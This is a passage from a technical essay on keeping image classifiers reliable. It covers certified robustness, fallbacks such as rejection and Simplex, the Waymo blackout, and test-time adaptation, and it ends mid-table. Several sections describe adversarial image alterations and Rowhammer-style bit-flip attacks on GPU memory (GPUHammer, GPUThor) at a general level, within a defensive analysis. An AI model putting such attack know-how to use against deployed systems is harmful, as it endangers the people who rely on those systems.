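$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the answer. $R$ is the certified radius. $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on a standard bell curve below which a share $p$ of the area lies. The formula allows for the worst case, in which all the other copies fall into one rival class.

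Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the network labels 90% of the noisy copies "mole". $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28, so the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. After an alteration of length 0.3, the share of copies labeled "mole" is still at least $\Phi(1.28 - 0.3/0.5)$, or about 75%. At a length of 0.64, that share could drop to 50%, and the rival class could win.

The protection offered by a radius of 0.64 depends on the image's size. A change spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a small CIFAR photograph can be about 2.9 brightness levels per value, but only about 0.4 over the 150,528 values of a 224-by-224-pixel photograph. For the larger photograph, the certificate would not cover an attacker who can change every value by 4 levels, as in the ImageNet test.

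The true share $p$ is unknown, so the software estimates it from a sample. If the network labels all of 1,000 noisy copies "mole", then $p$ is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 1.23. The guarantee is therefore limited even when all the labels agree, and it takes 1,000 runs of the network for one photograph. The network also has to learn to classify noisy images, which usually makes it less accurate. If no class has a clear majority, the software rejects the photograph.

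The guarantee covers only the stability of a prediction, so a network that confidently mistakes a melanoma for a mole can still have a large certified radius for that wrong answer. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size.

### Verifying the space between test points

All these scores depend on the images in the test set, but the clinic's next patient will bring a different image. For decision trees, Calzavara and colleagues address this gap with their stricter measure, "resilience", which also requires stable answers throughout each test point's neighbourhood. "Neighbourhood robustness" would be a clearer name.

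Their example is a tree with two features, A and B. When A is at most 10, the tree assigns one class if B is at most 5 and the other if B is higher. An attacker may change one feature by up to 1. Take a test patient with A = 8 and B = 6.3. The attacker can lower B only to 5.3, which is still above the threshold, so this input counts as robust if the tree classifies it correctly. But for a patient with the same A and B = 5.9, the attacker could lower B to 4.9 and change the class. If the neighbourhood extends 0.5 in each direction, it includes this second patient, so the original input fails the stricter test.

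Nobody can check all the neighbours one by one, because there are infinitely many. The verification program works with boxes of inputs instead:

1. It starts with a box that contains every possible input and divides it at each threshold on the way down the tree. For each box it records where an attacker could move the inputs and how much of the attacker's budget that would use.
2. At the bottom of the tree, it looks for inputs that reach one class unaltered and a different class after an alteration. In the example, one such box has A up to 10 and B between 5 and 6.
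3. It treats everything outside these boxes as stable. A test input passes if it is robust and its whole neighbourhood lies in the stable region.

The stable region depends only on the tree, so engineers can calculate it once and reuse it with any test set. In operation, the classifier can also classify only the inputs inside the region and reject all others.

Verification gets harder when many trees vote on the answer, because the number of boxes can grow exponentially. Verifying a single tree took less than a second, nine trees took seconds, and 17 trees took about 16 minutes on 20 parallel threads. Stopping the program early leaves some stable inputs unproven but does not risk a false guarantee.

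Calzavara and colleagues consider ordinary robustness scores too optimistic, and their experiments show why. They created 100 alternative test sets by shifting every test input slightly, and kept only those on which accuracy stayed about the same. In one test with seven trees and breast-cancer data, accuracy varied from 94.1% to 95.6%, but robustness varied from 90.4% to 95.6%, so a developer with a lucky test set could report 95.6% robustness in good faith.

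The stricter measure can even reverse a ranking. These are the results for two trees of depth five on the same data:

| Training | Accuracy | Robustness | Neighbourhood robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6% | 91.1% | 87.4% |
| Against attacks | 95.6% | 94.1% | 79.3% |

Training against attacks seems to improve the tree by three points on the ordinary score, but it makes the tree eight points worse across the neighbourhoods. The 79.3% isn't low just because the program makes conservative estimates, since the tree's exact robustness was also 79.3% when the researchers replaced test inputs with their most vulnerable neighbours.

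So far, the method has been feasible for small sets of trees and simple tables of numbers, which are much easier to analyse than photographs. The result also depends on the size of the neighbourhood, which the evaluator chooses. A large neighbourhood may cross a real boundary between healthy and ill patients, and the evaluator can't tell because the neighbours' correct labels are unknown. The measure would then penalise a tree for putting its boundary in the right place.

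### Protecting the stored weights

All of these guarantees assume that the weights in memory are the ones the engineers verified. A single flipped bit can break that assumption. Computers commonly store a weight in 32 bits: one for the sign, eight for an exponent $e$ and 23 for a fraction $m$, known as the mantissa. For ordinary values, the stored number is

$$(-1)^s \times 2^{\,e-127} \times \left(1 + \frac{m}{2^{23}}\right)$$

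A weight of 0.5 has $s = 0$, $e = 126$ and $m = 0$. These are the effects of flipping different bits:

| Flipped bit | New value |
|---|---|
| Last bit of the mantissa | 0.5 plus about 6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Lowest bit of the exponent | 1.0 |
| Second-highest bit of the exponent | about 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰, practically zero |
| Highest bit of the exponent | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

A weight of 10³⁸ can overwhelm everything else the network computes. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated this danger on a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most neural networks. Flipping one bit in the memory of an Nvidia A6000 reduced the accuracy of each of five ImageNet models to below 1%. In the worst case, accuracy fell from 80% to 0.1%, equivalent to random guessing among 1,000 classes. An attacker can choose the most damaging bit to flip, whereas the joint-training experiments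 in the previous section flipped bits at random, and most random flips do less harm.

Error-correcting memory is the usual defence. It stores check bits along with the data, and each check bit records whether a certain group of data bits contains an odd or even number of ones. If one bit flips, the pattern of mismatched checks identifies it, and the memory flips it back. If two bits flip, the usual codes can detect the error but can't repair it. Lin and colleagues observed only single-bit flips, which error correction would have repaired. On the A6000, error correction slows classification by up to 10% and takes up 6.25% of the memory.

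Engineers can also limit the network's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. If a layer never produces an activation above 12 on a large set of normal photographs, the software can cut any higher value down to 12, so that a weight of 10³⁸ no longer swamps the layers that follow. This takes one comparison per activation, far less computation than the layer's multiplications. But the limit doesn't catch a weight that has dropped to zero or changed sign, because the resulting activations may look normal. It may also cut off legitimate values if the photographs used to set it were too similar.

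Redundancy takes three times the computation if three copies of the classifier run on separate hardware and the majority decides. If each copy fails independently in 1% of cases, two or more fail together in about 0.03%. The vote doesn't help against an altered photograph that misleads the classifier, because all three copies are identical and make the same mistake.

A fixed classifier allows one more check that takes very little computation. Before release, engineers compute a checksum, a short number derived from all the weights. The software recomputes it regularly, and any difference means that the weights have changed. The software can then load a clean copy, as long as the memory itself still works. If a classifier rewrites its own weights, each legitimate update also changes the checksum, so the software needs some other way to tell learning from damage.

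### The limits of a stated guarantee

The main objection to this approach is that a guarantee covers only the disturbances specified in it. A model that is robust to small pixel changes may not be robust to bad weather. Croce and colleagues tested four models on 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary model classified 74.4% of them correctly, while the three adversarially trained models scored between 22.0% and 38.8%. Adversarial training does help on average across the corruptions in that collection, such as noise and blur, but a developer who knew only the robust accuracy would have had no warning about fog.

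Error-correcting memory has since run into the same problem. In August 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto defeated it on four models of Nvidia workstation card, The Next Web reported in *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. They caused 387 double errors, which the memory detected but couldn't repair. In two other cases, three bits flipped together and the memory "corrected" them to a wrong value without raising an alarm. The memory met its designers' guarantee, which covered only single and double errors.

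Defenders of fixed classifiers can reply that operators can check a stated envelope, the set of conditions a guarantee covers. A general claim that a classifier is resilient gives them nothing so specific to check. The workstation cards support this reply. Their envelope was explicit, so the researchers could show exactly where it ended, and operators know what to look for. The Next Web reports the researchers' advice to treat a sudden rise in corrected errors as a sign of attack. OSG (2026), a network that shares computing power for research, warns operators that a driver update alone doesn't fully fix the flaw and tells them to verify that error correction is on.

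The reply is weaker for attacks on inputs. Randomised smoothing can calculate a certified radius for an incoming photograph, and the classifier would have given the same answer for any original within that distance. But the software doesn't have the original, so it can't check whether the attacker stayed within the radius.

Concept drift is harder still for a fixed classifier. After dermatologists revise their criteria, the clinic's classifier will keep labelling the reclassified lesions as moles. The proof of stability remains valid and the checksum still matches, so neither reveals the error. Someone has to notice the change, then train and verify a new version. Patients with those lesions will keep receiving the old classification until the clinic installs it.

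## The case for fallbacks around a classifier that will sometimes fail

Every guarantee for a fixed classifier holds only within stated limits, and fog, new diagnostic criteria or a determined attacker can take the classifier outside them. Systems engineers therefore plan for what happens to the patient or passenger when the classifier is wrong. They believe safety has to come from the parts of the system around the classifier.

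Delseny and colleagues consider the whole system, rather than the classifier alone, only when they discuss resilience in their narrower sense of the word. With a systems approach, the classifier can be less reliable, because it may fail as long as something else catches the failure. But the system then needs an alarm that goes off in time and a fallback that can handle the work.

### Rejecting uncertain answers

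The simplest alarm is a threshold on the classifier's confidence. The table compares the skin clinic's 80% threshold with several others, using invented figures for 1,000 photographs, 100 of which the classifier gets wrong.

| Threshold | Photographs rejected | Coverage | Correct answers rejected | Errors left | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100 | 10.0% |
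| 60% | 50 | 95% | 26 | 76 | 8.0% |
| 80% | 150 | 85% | 96 | 46 | 5.4% |
| 90% | 300 | 70% | 224 | 24 | 3.4% |
| 99% | 600 | 40% | 509 | 9 | 2.3% |

A plot of the last column against coverage is called a coverage–error curve, and it shows how much coverage is lost for each reduction in error. Raising the threshold from 80% to 90% sends the dermatologist 150 more photographs and catches 22 more errors, or about one for every seven additional photographs. Raising it again to 99% catches only one more error for every 20 additional photographs.

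The best threshold depends on what an error costs. Suppose a wrong answer does as much harm as $k$ unnecessary reviews, and the classifier's answer is right with probability $p$. Rejection is worthwhile when the expected harm of answering, $(1-p)k$, is more than the cost of one review:

$$(1-p)\,k > 1 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p < 1 - \frac{1}{k}$$

If an error is as bad as 10 reviews, the threshold should be 90%. If it is as bad as 100, the threshold should be 99%. But some errors are worse than others. A photograph scored 95% mole and 5% melanoma passes a 90% threshold. If a missed melanoma is as bad as 100 reviews, the expected harm of answering "mole" is equal to five reviews, so the dermatologist should see the photograph. The clinic can handle such cases by also sending the dermatologist any photograph whose melanoma score exceeds a separate limit.

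All of this assumes the classifier's confidence is accurate. In the table, 400 photographs have a confidence of at least 99%, so a well-calibrated classifier would get at most about four of them wrong. This one gets nine wrong, and all nine pass even the strictest threshold in the table.

### Detecting inputs unlike the training data

Dymond distinguishes a classifier's uncertainty that comes from the data, as with a lesion on the border between two classes, from uncertainty that arises because the training data don't represent the input. The second kind is more dangerous because the confidence score may stay high. Dymond's example is AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. In the one game it lost to a world champion, it rated its chance of winning as high until a pivotal move.

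A detector for unfamiliar inputs therefore needs a different measurement. One common choice is the distance between the new input and the training data:

$$s(x) = \min_i \lVert z(x) - z_i \rVert$$

Here $z(x)$ is the list of features that the network computes for the input $x$, and $z_i$ is the same list for training image $i$. A photograph of a carpet should lie far from every skin lesion in the training set. The developer chooses a distance limit that, for example, 95% of ordinary photographs fall within, and the software rejects any photograph that exceeds it.

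Even a fairly good detector raises many false alarms when unfamiliar inputs are rare. If 10 of the clinic's 1,000 photographs are unfamiliar, and the detector catches eight of them but also flags about 50 of the 990 ordinary ones, only about one alarm in seven is real.

The catch rate also depends on the kind of unfamiliar input. Dymond separates "known unknowns", which developers can anticipate and test, from "unknown unknowns", which they can't. A detector that flags every image of a carpet may still miss a rare skin disease that looks much like a mole.

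Mathematics sets a limit on every such detector. Let $P$ be the distribution of ordinary inputs and $Q$ that of unfamiliar ones. If a detector flags a share $\alpha$ of the ordinary inputs and a share $\beta$ of the unfamiliar ones, then

$$\beta - \alpha \le \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any one set of inputs. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The inequality holds because the inputs that trigger the alarm are such a set. If the distance is 0.3, a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate can catch at most 35% of the unfamiliar inputs. A larger network can't raise that limit, but a new measurement might, such as a second photograph under different light.

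Learning to detect unfamiliar inputs is hard even when the familiar distribution $P$ and the unfamiliar distribution $Q$ don't overlap, because the developer has examples from $P$ but none from $Q$. The detector has to accept ordinary photographs that differ somewhat from the training set, so it must accept a region around the training data, including any unfamiliar inputs that fall inside it. Guaranteeing detection therefore requires an assumption about which unfamiliar inputs can occur, and an attacker has an incentive to violate that assumption.

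### Coarser answers and simpler models

Sending every doubtful case to a person is expensive, and sometimes a less precise answer is enough. Suppose a car's classifier scores an object 48% pedestrian and 47% cyclist. Neither score passes a 90% threshold, but together they give 95% for "person on the road", and the car should brake in either case. Dymond's example is a rescue drone that can tell an area is flooded but not what kind of land is under the water. A broader class helps only if the same action suits all its members. A class that combined moles with melanomas would hide the distinction that treatment depends on.

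The system can also switch to a simpler model that is less accurate in normal conditions but depends less on whatever has changed. Suppose the clinic keeps a small model that uses only the outline of a lesion and is right 78% of the time with any camera. If, in the earlier new-camera example, the system switched to this model immediately and used it until retraining had brought the main classifier back to 78%, the lost area would shrink from 600 to 312 points × batches, and the resilience index would rise from 0.93 to about 0.97.

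That calculation assumes that the software detects the new camera immediately. Detecting such a change usually requires a monitor that tracks error over many inputs, because each photograph may look normal by itself.

### Voting among different models

Engineers can combine models with different architectures, training data or sensors. This helps only if the models fail on different inputs, so a vote among identical copies doesn't help against a misleading photograph.

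If three models each err on 10% of photographs and fail independently, two or more are wrong together on

$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 2.8\%$$

of them. Now suppose that 5% of the photographs are so blurred that all three models fail. To keep each model's total at 10%, let each one fail independently on about 5.3% of the rest. The vote then fails on about 5.8% of photographs. Each model is as accurate as before, but the shared weakness has more than doubled the failures of the group.

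Models that differ only in architecture may still fail together, since alterations that fool one network often fool another. A camera and a radar have less in common, though heavy rain can affect both. The system can also use disagreement among models as a warning and reject a case when the vote is split, but this doesn't help when all the models make the same mistake.

### A verified backup and a safe stop

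The Simplex architecture comes from control engineering, where the problem is to use a powerful controller that nobody can fully verify. It has three parts:

1. An advanced controller, which may contain neural networks, runs the system in normal conditions.
2. A backup controller does much less, but it is simple enough for engineers to prove that it works.
3. A switch checks many times a second whether the backup could still keep the system safe. If waiting for the next check might make that impossible, the backup takes over now.

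For a car, the backup might simply brake. The advanced controller may keep driving as long as the clear distance ahead, $d$, satisfies

$$d > v\,\Delta t + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Here $v$ is the speed, $\Delta t$ the time between checks and $a$ the braking deceleration. At 15 metres per second (54 km/h), with ten checks a second and braking at 6 m/s², the car needs 1.5 + 18.75 metres, or about 20 metres, to stop before a stationary obstacle. Engineers don't have to prove anything about the neural network.

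They do depend on $d$ being correct. If a classifier decides what counts as an obstacle and misses a pedestrian, the switch will use the wrong distance, so the measurement should come from a source independent of the classifier, such as a laser scanner. Simplex also needs an action that is safe whatever the classifier got wrong. The clinic has no such action, because sending every patient home would leave melanomas untreated.

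For an automated car, the last resort is a minimal-risk stop. J3016, a widely used standard that sorts driving automation into levels, calls the resulting state a "minimal risk condition". Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, argues that this definition should include a minimum that a stop must meet before it counts. A car that stops in the middle of a junction instead of on the shoulder endangers other people. Smith adds that if a car simply waits for remote help in a live traffic lane, when a human driver wouldn't, it arguably belongs in level 3, where a person must be ready to take over, rather than level 4, where the car needs no such rescue.

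### When a whole fleet needs help at once

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco on 20 December 2025, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but the software sometimes asks a remote worker to confirm that the car may proceed, and the car waits for the reply. This works like a classifier that rejects an input and defers to a human.

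Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests created a backlog and slowed the replies. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) said that the first hours passed without notable problems. Requests rose far above normal at about 5 p.m., and the company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

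Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and in the rest, workers had to retrieve it manually. The count includes stops in ordinary congestion as well as those at dark traffic lights.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents with automated cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency workers had moved its cars, while the city documented at least four. The city warns that its staff had more urgent work than keeping count, so the true figures are probably higher.

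A simple calculation shows how such a backlog builds up. If $\lambda$ requests arrive per minute and $c$ workers each answer $\mu$ per minute, the number waiting after $t$ minutes is roughly

$$B(t) = (\lambda - c\mu)\,t \qquad \text{when } \lambda > c\mu$$

Ten workers who each answer two requests a minute from cars can handle up to 20 a minute, so they easily keep up with 10. If the rate rises to 30 for half an hour, 300 cars will be waiting by the end, and the last one will wait 15 minutes. Clearing the backlog will take another half-hour after the rate falls back to 10. In San Francisco, most incident reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service.

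A company that plans its staffing around average demand will miss this danger. If 1,000 cars each had an independent 1% chance of needing help in a given minute, there would almost always be fewer than 20 requests. A power cut removes that independence, just as the blurred photographs did for the three voting models. It can also disable the fallback. Waymo's own facilities lost power that afternoon, and Smith points out that a wireless network failure would have cut the cars off from remote help.

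According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company had about 70 remote workers on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars in February 2026, or one for every 43. The workers answer questions and give advice but do not drive. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reports that at a hearing in March, Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors its ratio of remote operators to cars or when it would expand its capacity. In Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), Senator Markey says none of the seven companies he questioned revealed how often remote workers step in. Without that number, outsiders can't calculate how well remote workers cover a fleet.

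Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of automated cars, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". His assessment supports the systems view that testing the classifier alone is not enough. The event also shows a weakness of relying on fallbacks, because each car that waited for help as a precaution added to the traffic jam.

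Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of requests to remote assistance. It now gets an alert when requests about dark lights surge, and it can mark a region as blacked out. In ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), a Waymo manager explains that cars in such a region no longer need to contact remote assistance at dark lights. This is reasonable, because a dark light is much more likely to be without power during a known blackout. But the change removes a human check, and Waymo's public figure of 7,000 crossings doesn't separate those with a confirmation from those without.

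Others want proof that the fallback has enough capacity. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), the robotics researcher Missy Cummings calls for federal rules requiring backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. San Francisco wants companies to test emergency plans with the city and expand them as fleets grow. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* announces a rule requiring companies to respond to calls from emergency workers within 30 seconds. That would address the long hotline waits but not the time a car spends waiting at a junction.

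In November 2026, Waymo paused its Bay Area service ahead of storms because several of its taxis had stalled in heavy rain the week before, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). A pause prevents cars from getting stranded, but it also reduces coverage to zero. The same article reports that Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars in May after some had driven into flooded roads in Texas. Remote assistance can't fix that kind of failure if no alarm goes off.

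### How well people cope with a failing classifier

A human fallback also needs to make good decisions, which may be hard for someone used to a reliable machine. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reanalysed five public studies with 1,074 participants in total to measure how people perform when their AI's advice gets worse.

The clearest result comes from a chess experiment with 100 participants and 30 problems. Participants chose a move, saw the AI's advice and then made a final choice. In one group, the advice was good 80% of the time for the first 20 problems and 20% of the time after that. The group's share of good final moves was 69.6% over the last ten problems before the change. It fell to 20.8% over the next five problems and recovered to only 32.8% over the five after that. The resilience index, applied here to people, is the average of the last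 two figures divided by the level before the change, which is 0.385.

Liu found no similar drop in the moves that participants chose before seeing the advice. They could still play as well as before, but after seeing it they gave up good moves for bad ones. Of the 48 participants whose earlier performance was high enough for a stable comparison, only four (8.3%) got back to 90% of that performance. Ten problems leave little time to adapt, and few real systems go so suddenly from mostly right to mostly wrong. Liu also inspected the datasets while developing the method, so a new experiment should test the result.

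Experience may help people resist wrong AI advice. In a study of 223 participants with an average of 15.5 years in dermatology, wrong advice reduced the share of correct answers from 51.0% to 43.9%. Among non-experts judging art, the share fell from 51.2% to 34.0%, though the tasks are too different for a strict comparison. But when the dermatology participants' first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the correct answer only about 10% of the time. In the art study, people who did better under wrong advice tended to do worse when the advice was right, so telling users to distrust the AI would lose some of its benefit.

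For the clinic, these results are a reason to hide the classifier's answer when it rejects a photograph. The dermatologist would then judge the lesion without seeing a suggestion already flagged as unreliable. That precaution doesn't help with confident errors, which look like any other answer. Training may not help much either. In a logic experiment with 249 participants, a tutorial helped people who had misjudged their own performance to judge it more accurately, but it did not measurably improve their final answers after wrong advice. The estimated effect on those answers across participants was −1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −8.9 to 6.0).

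## The case for classifiers that repair and improve themselves in operation

Human reviewers and simpler backup models can cover for a failing classifier, but they don't restore it. Someone still has to find the cause, collect labels, retrain and test. In the new-camera example, the skin clinic needed 30 batches of photographs to get back to 90% accuracy. If something important changed every 25 batches, accuracy would never return to that level. Supporters of self-repair conclude that a classifier has to recover, and ideally improve, while it is in use.

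The right repair depends on what has gone wrong. If the weights are damaged, the software can try to restore them to their known correct state. If the weights are intact but poorly suited to photographs from a new camera, test-time adaptation adjusts them to the new images. If the cause is unclear, the system may need to diagnose the problem before it changes anything.

### Restoring damaged weights

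Checksums are the usual way to detect damage. If the software keeps a separate checksum for each block of weights, a mismatch also shows where the damage is. A 32-bit checksum fails to detect random damage about once in four billion cases. An attacker who can write to memory might also replace the checksum, so the checksum belongs in protected storage.

A checksum covers only the stored weights, so it still matches when a faulty processor makes errors multiplying them. Rerunning stored reference photographs, as Moskalenko and colleagues do with their 128 diagnostic images, can catch such errors but can miss damage that affects only other kinds of photographs.

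The simplest repair is to reload the damaged block from a clean copy. A device without room for a full copy can reconstruct the block from parity data. Suppose three blocks contain the bits 1010, 0110 and 0111. The software stores a fourth block, 1011, chosen so that every position has an even number of ones across the four blocks. If the second block is damaged, the software can recover its contents, 0110, from the other three. With 16 blocks of weights, the parity block adds 6.25% to the memory. It can't restore two blocks that fail at once.

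Even engineers who want a fixed classifier can accept repair by reloading or reconstruction, because both restore the exact weights that engineers tested, and a checksum can confirm the match. Fine-tuning can work around a permanently stuck memory cell, but it creates a new classifier.

### How a classifier can adapt without labels

Test-time adaptation deals with inputs that have changed. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020), its best-known early method, is designed to adapt a classifier using only its own weights and unlabelled new images, because a system often has to keep answering before anyone can collect labels, and the original training data may be private or too large to process again.

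Tent adjusts the network's normalisation layers, which rescale each channel (a type of feature that the network measures across an image):

$$x' = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

Here $x$ is the channel's value, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are its mean and standard deviation. Training sets the scale $\gamma$ and the shift $\beta$. These two settings make up less than 1% of the network's parameters, and Tent leaves all the other weights alone. For each batch of images, it does the following:

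1. It replaces the $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from training with values calculated from the current batch.
2. It classifies the images and measures how uncertain the predictions are.
3. It changes $\gamma$ and $\beta$ slightly in the direction that would make the predictions more certain. The change takes effect with the next batch.

The first step can remove a simple shift by itself. Suppose a redness channel had a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1 with the clinic's old camera, and the new camera adds 0.1 to every reading. A lesion that used to read 0.3 now reads 0.4. Its normalised value would jump from 1 to 2 with the old statistics, but stays at 1 with the new mean of 0.3.

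The measure of uncertainty is the entropy of the class scores:

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

With two classes, entropy is highest (0.69) when both scores are 0.5 and zero when one score is 1. A photograph with scores of 0.6 for mole and 0.4 for melanoma has an entropy of 0.67. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 would give 0.33.

Let $y$ be the raw number for mole minus the raw number for melanoma, and $p$ the score for mole. The slope of the entropy is

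$$\frac{dH}{dy} = -\,y\,p\,(1-p)$$

so a step that lowers the entropy always moves $y$ further from zero. The 0.6/0.4 photograph starts with $y = 0.41$. If the software could adjust this one prediction directly with a step size of 1, the mole score would rise to 0.62 and then to 0.65. The correct label doesn't appear anywhere in the formula. If the lesion is a melanoma, the update makes a wrong answer more confident.

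Wang and colleagues recognised that a single prediction can be optimised trivially by giving the leading class a score of 1. They therefore optimise whole batches, in which all the images share the same $\gamma$ and $\beta$. Suppose two photographs lean clearly towards mole ($y = 1.5$), a third leans slightly towards melanoma ($y = -0.4$), and one shared shift moves all three. The formula gives the two clear cases a pull of about 0.22 each towards mole and the third a pull of 0.10 towards melanoma, so the shift goes towards mole. Once the shift reaches 0.5, the third photograph's mole score has risen from 0.40 to 0.52.

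The update based on the clear cases has corrected an error if the third lesion is a mole whose score the new camera had distorted, but has created one if the lesion is a melanoma. The method therefore relies on confident predictions being right more often than uncertain ones. Wang and colleagues found this pattern on artificially corrupted CIFAR-100 photographs. But repeated updates can also reinforce the classifier's mistakes until it collapses.

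### Gains on corrupted images

The usual test adds 15 types of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, to standard photographs at five levels of severity. The resulting datasets have "-C" in their names. The table shows Tent's error rates at the highest severity on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C. In the last row, the network was trained on photographs of house numbers and tested on handwritten digits.

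| Test images | No adaptation | New $\mu$ and $\sigma$ only | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 40.8% | 17.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 67.2% | 42.6% | 37.3% |
| Handwritten digits | 18.2% | 15.7% | 10.0% |

Recalculating $\mu$ and $\sigma$ accounts for more than 80% of the improvement on the two corrupted collections, and it involves no learning from the classifier's own predictions. Entropy minimisation matters more for the digits. On ImageNet-C, recalculating these statistics alone gave an error of 49.9%, averaged over all severities, and adding entropy minimisation cut it to 44.0%. Training a network in advance to be robust, without external images, gave an error of 50.2% at best.

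Tent also failed on one task, where it raised the error of a network trained on handwritten digits and tested on house numbers from 71.3% to 79.8%. Making the network's predictions more confident did not help because so many of them were wrong at the start.

Later methods are more selective about which predictions to learn from. The survey *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) cites a finding from the work on one of them, EATA, that learning from very uncertain images can hurt performance. ReCAP, the method in *Beyond Entropy* (2025), measures how confident predictions are across a region around an image rather than at a single point.

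Hwang, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *The Batch Size Can Be One*, use an ideal position for each class as the target instead of the classifier's confidence. A corruption moves an image's features but leaves the final layer's boundaries between classes where they were, so their method, OriTTA, calculates these positions from the boundaries before any new image arrives. During use, it pulls an image's features towards the ideal position of the predicted class, but only if they are already fairly close to it.

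They tested seven methods on ImageNet-C at the highest severity, with images arriving one at a time and the original weights restored before each new type of corruption. These are the average accuracies for five of the methods:

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 (a transformer) |
|---|---|---|
| Tent | 24.1% | 51.0% |
| SAR | 35.9% | 57.8% |
| EATA | 38.2% | 62.2% |
| ReCAP | 46.9% | 65.0% |
| OriTTA | 49.6% | 65.6% |

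These figures rank the methods but don't measure how much they improve on a classifier that doesn't adapt. They also put Tent at a disadvantage, because its developers used batches of 64 on ImageNet. On the transformer, OriTTA leads ReCAP by only 0.6 points, so the choice of network can matter more than the choice between recent methods. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only artificial corruptions.

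*NEO* (2025) subtracts the average feature values of the new images, which re-centres the features without any optimisation. After one batch of 64 images, a transformer's accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 55.6% to 59.2%, which removes about one error in twelve. Adapting to images of one class also improved accuracy on the other 999. That would make sense if a corruption moves the features of every class in a similar way.

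Simple methods also suit devices that can run a network but can't train one. The method in *ZOTTA* (2026) avoids the backward calculation that training normally requires. It reached 44.9% accuracy on ImageNet-C with a ResNet-50, ahead of Tent and slightly behind SAR and EATA. But adaptation can lower accuracy. In *Tempora* (2026), LAME, a method that adjusts the network's outputs, reduced a transformer's accuracy on images with altered contrast from 32.6% to 25.7%.

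Even a perfect version of these methods would not solve concept drift, because only new labels can reveal it.

### Diagnosing the problem first

Test-time adaptation responds to every problem in the same way. In *Self-Healing Machine Learning*, Rauba, Seedat and colleagues (2024) criticise automatic retraining for the same reason. In their example, a faulty sensor makes 80% of the labels in one batch meaningless. A system that retrains on that batch because its accuracy has fallen will perform worse than if it had done nothing.

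The clinic's three kinds of change also need different treatments. The software could correct the new camera's colours before classification. The scores need adjusting for the rise in referrals, since melanomas are now more common. The revised criteria require new labels and retraining.

Rauba and colleagues propose four steps, which they illustrate with a model that predicts diabetes:

1. **Monitoring** estimates how likely it is that performance has fallen. In the example, the estimate is 95%.
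2. **Diagnosis** assigns a probability to each possible cause: 95% for bad data, 3% for concept drift and 2% for a model that fits its training data too closely.
3. **Adaptation** uses those probabilities to propose repairs. One is to delete impossible values, such as ages above 200, and retrain. Another is to let the model combine features in new ways.
4. **Testing** tries each repair on new data and selects the one with the smallest loss.

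The goal is to find the repair

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_t}\left[\ell\big(f^a(x),\,y\big)\right]$$

where $f^a$ is the model after repair $a$, $\ell$ is the loss on one case, and $P_t$ is the current distribution of cases and correct answers.

Rauba and colleagues measure the certainty of a diagnosis by its entropy, the same formula that Tent applies to class scores. The diabetes diagnosis has an entropy of 0.23, compared with 1.10 if all three causes were equally likely. Rauba and colleagues also prove that if the system picks one cause and then a repair for it, the best diagnosis has an entropy of zero. This is because the expected loss is an average over the causes, which is lowest when all the weight is on the cause whose repairs work best. But a diagnosis that is certain and wrong also has an entropy of zero. As with Tent, confidence is useful only if confident answers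 are usually correct, so the testing step has to catch wrong diagnoses.

### A language model as the diagnostician

Because nobody can list every cause of failure in advance, Rauba and colleagues built H-LLM, a system that uses a large language model to suggest causes. When a statistical test signals a change in the data, the language model receives a numerical summary of the data before and after the change and proposes several causes, each with evidence. In one case it flagged negative insulin values, which are impossible, and suggested data-entry errors. The language model then proposes repairs, and the software carries them out on trial versions of the classifier and compares the results.

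The main experiment used simulated diabetes data. The researchers changed the relationship between the features and the disease, and corrupted 5% of the values in some columns. The table shows the accuracy after these changes.

| Response | 2 columns corrupted | 4 | 6 | 8 |
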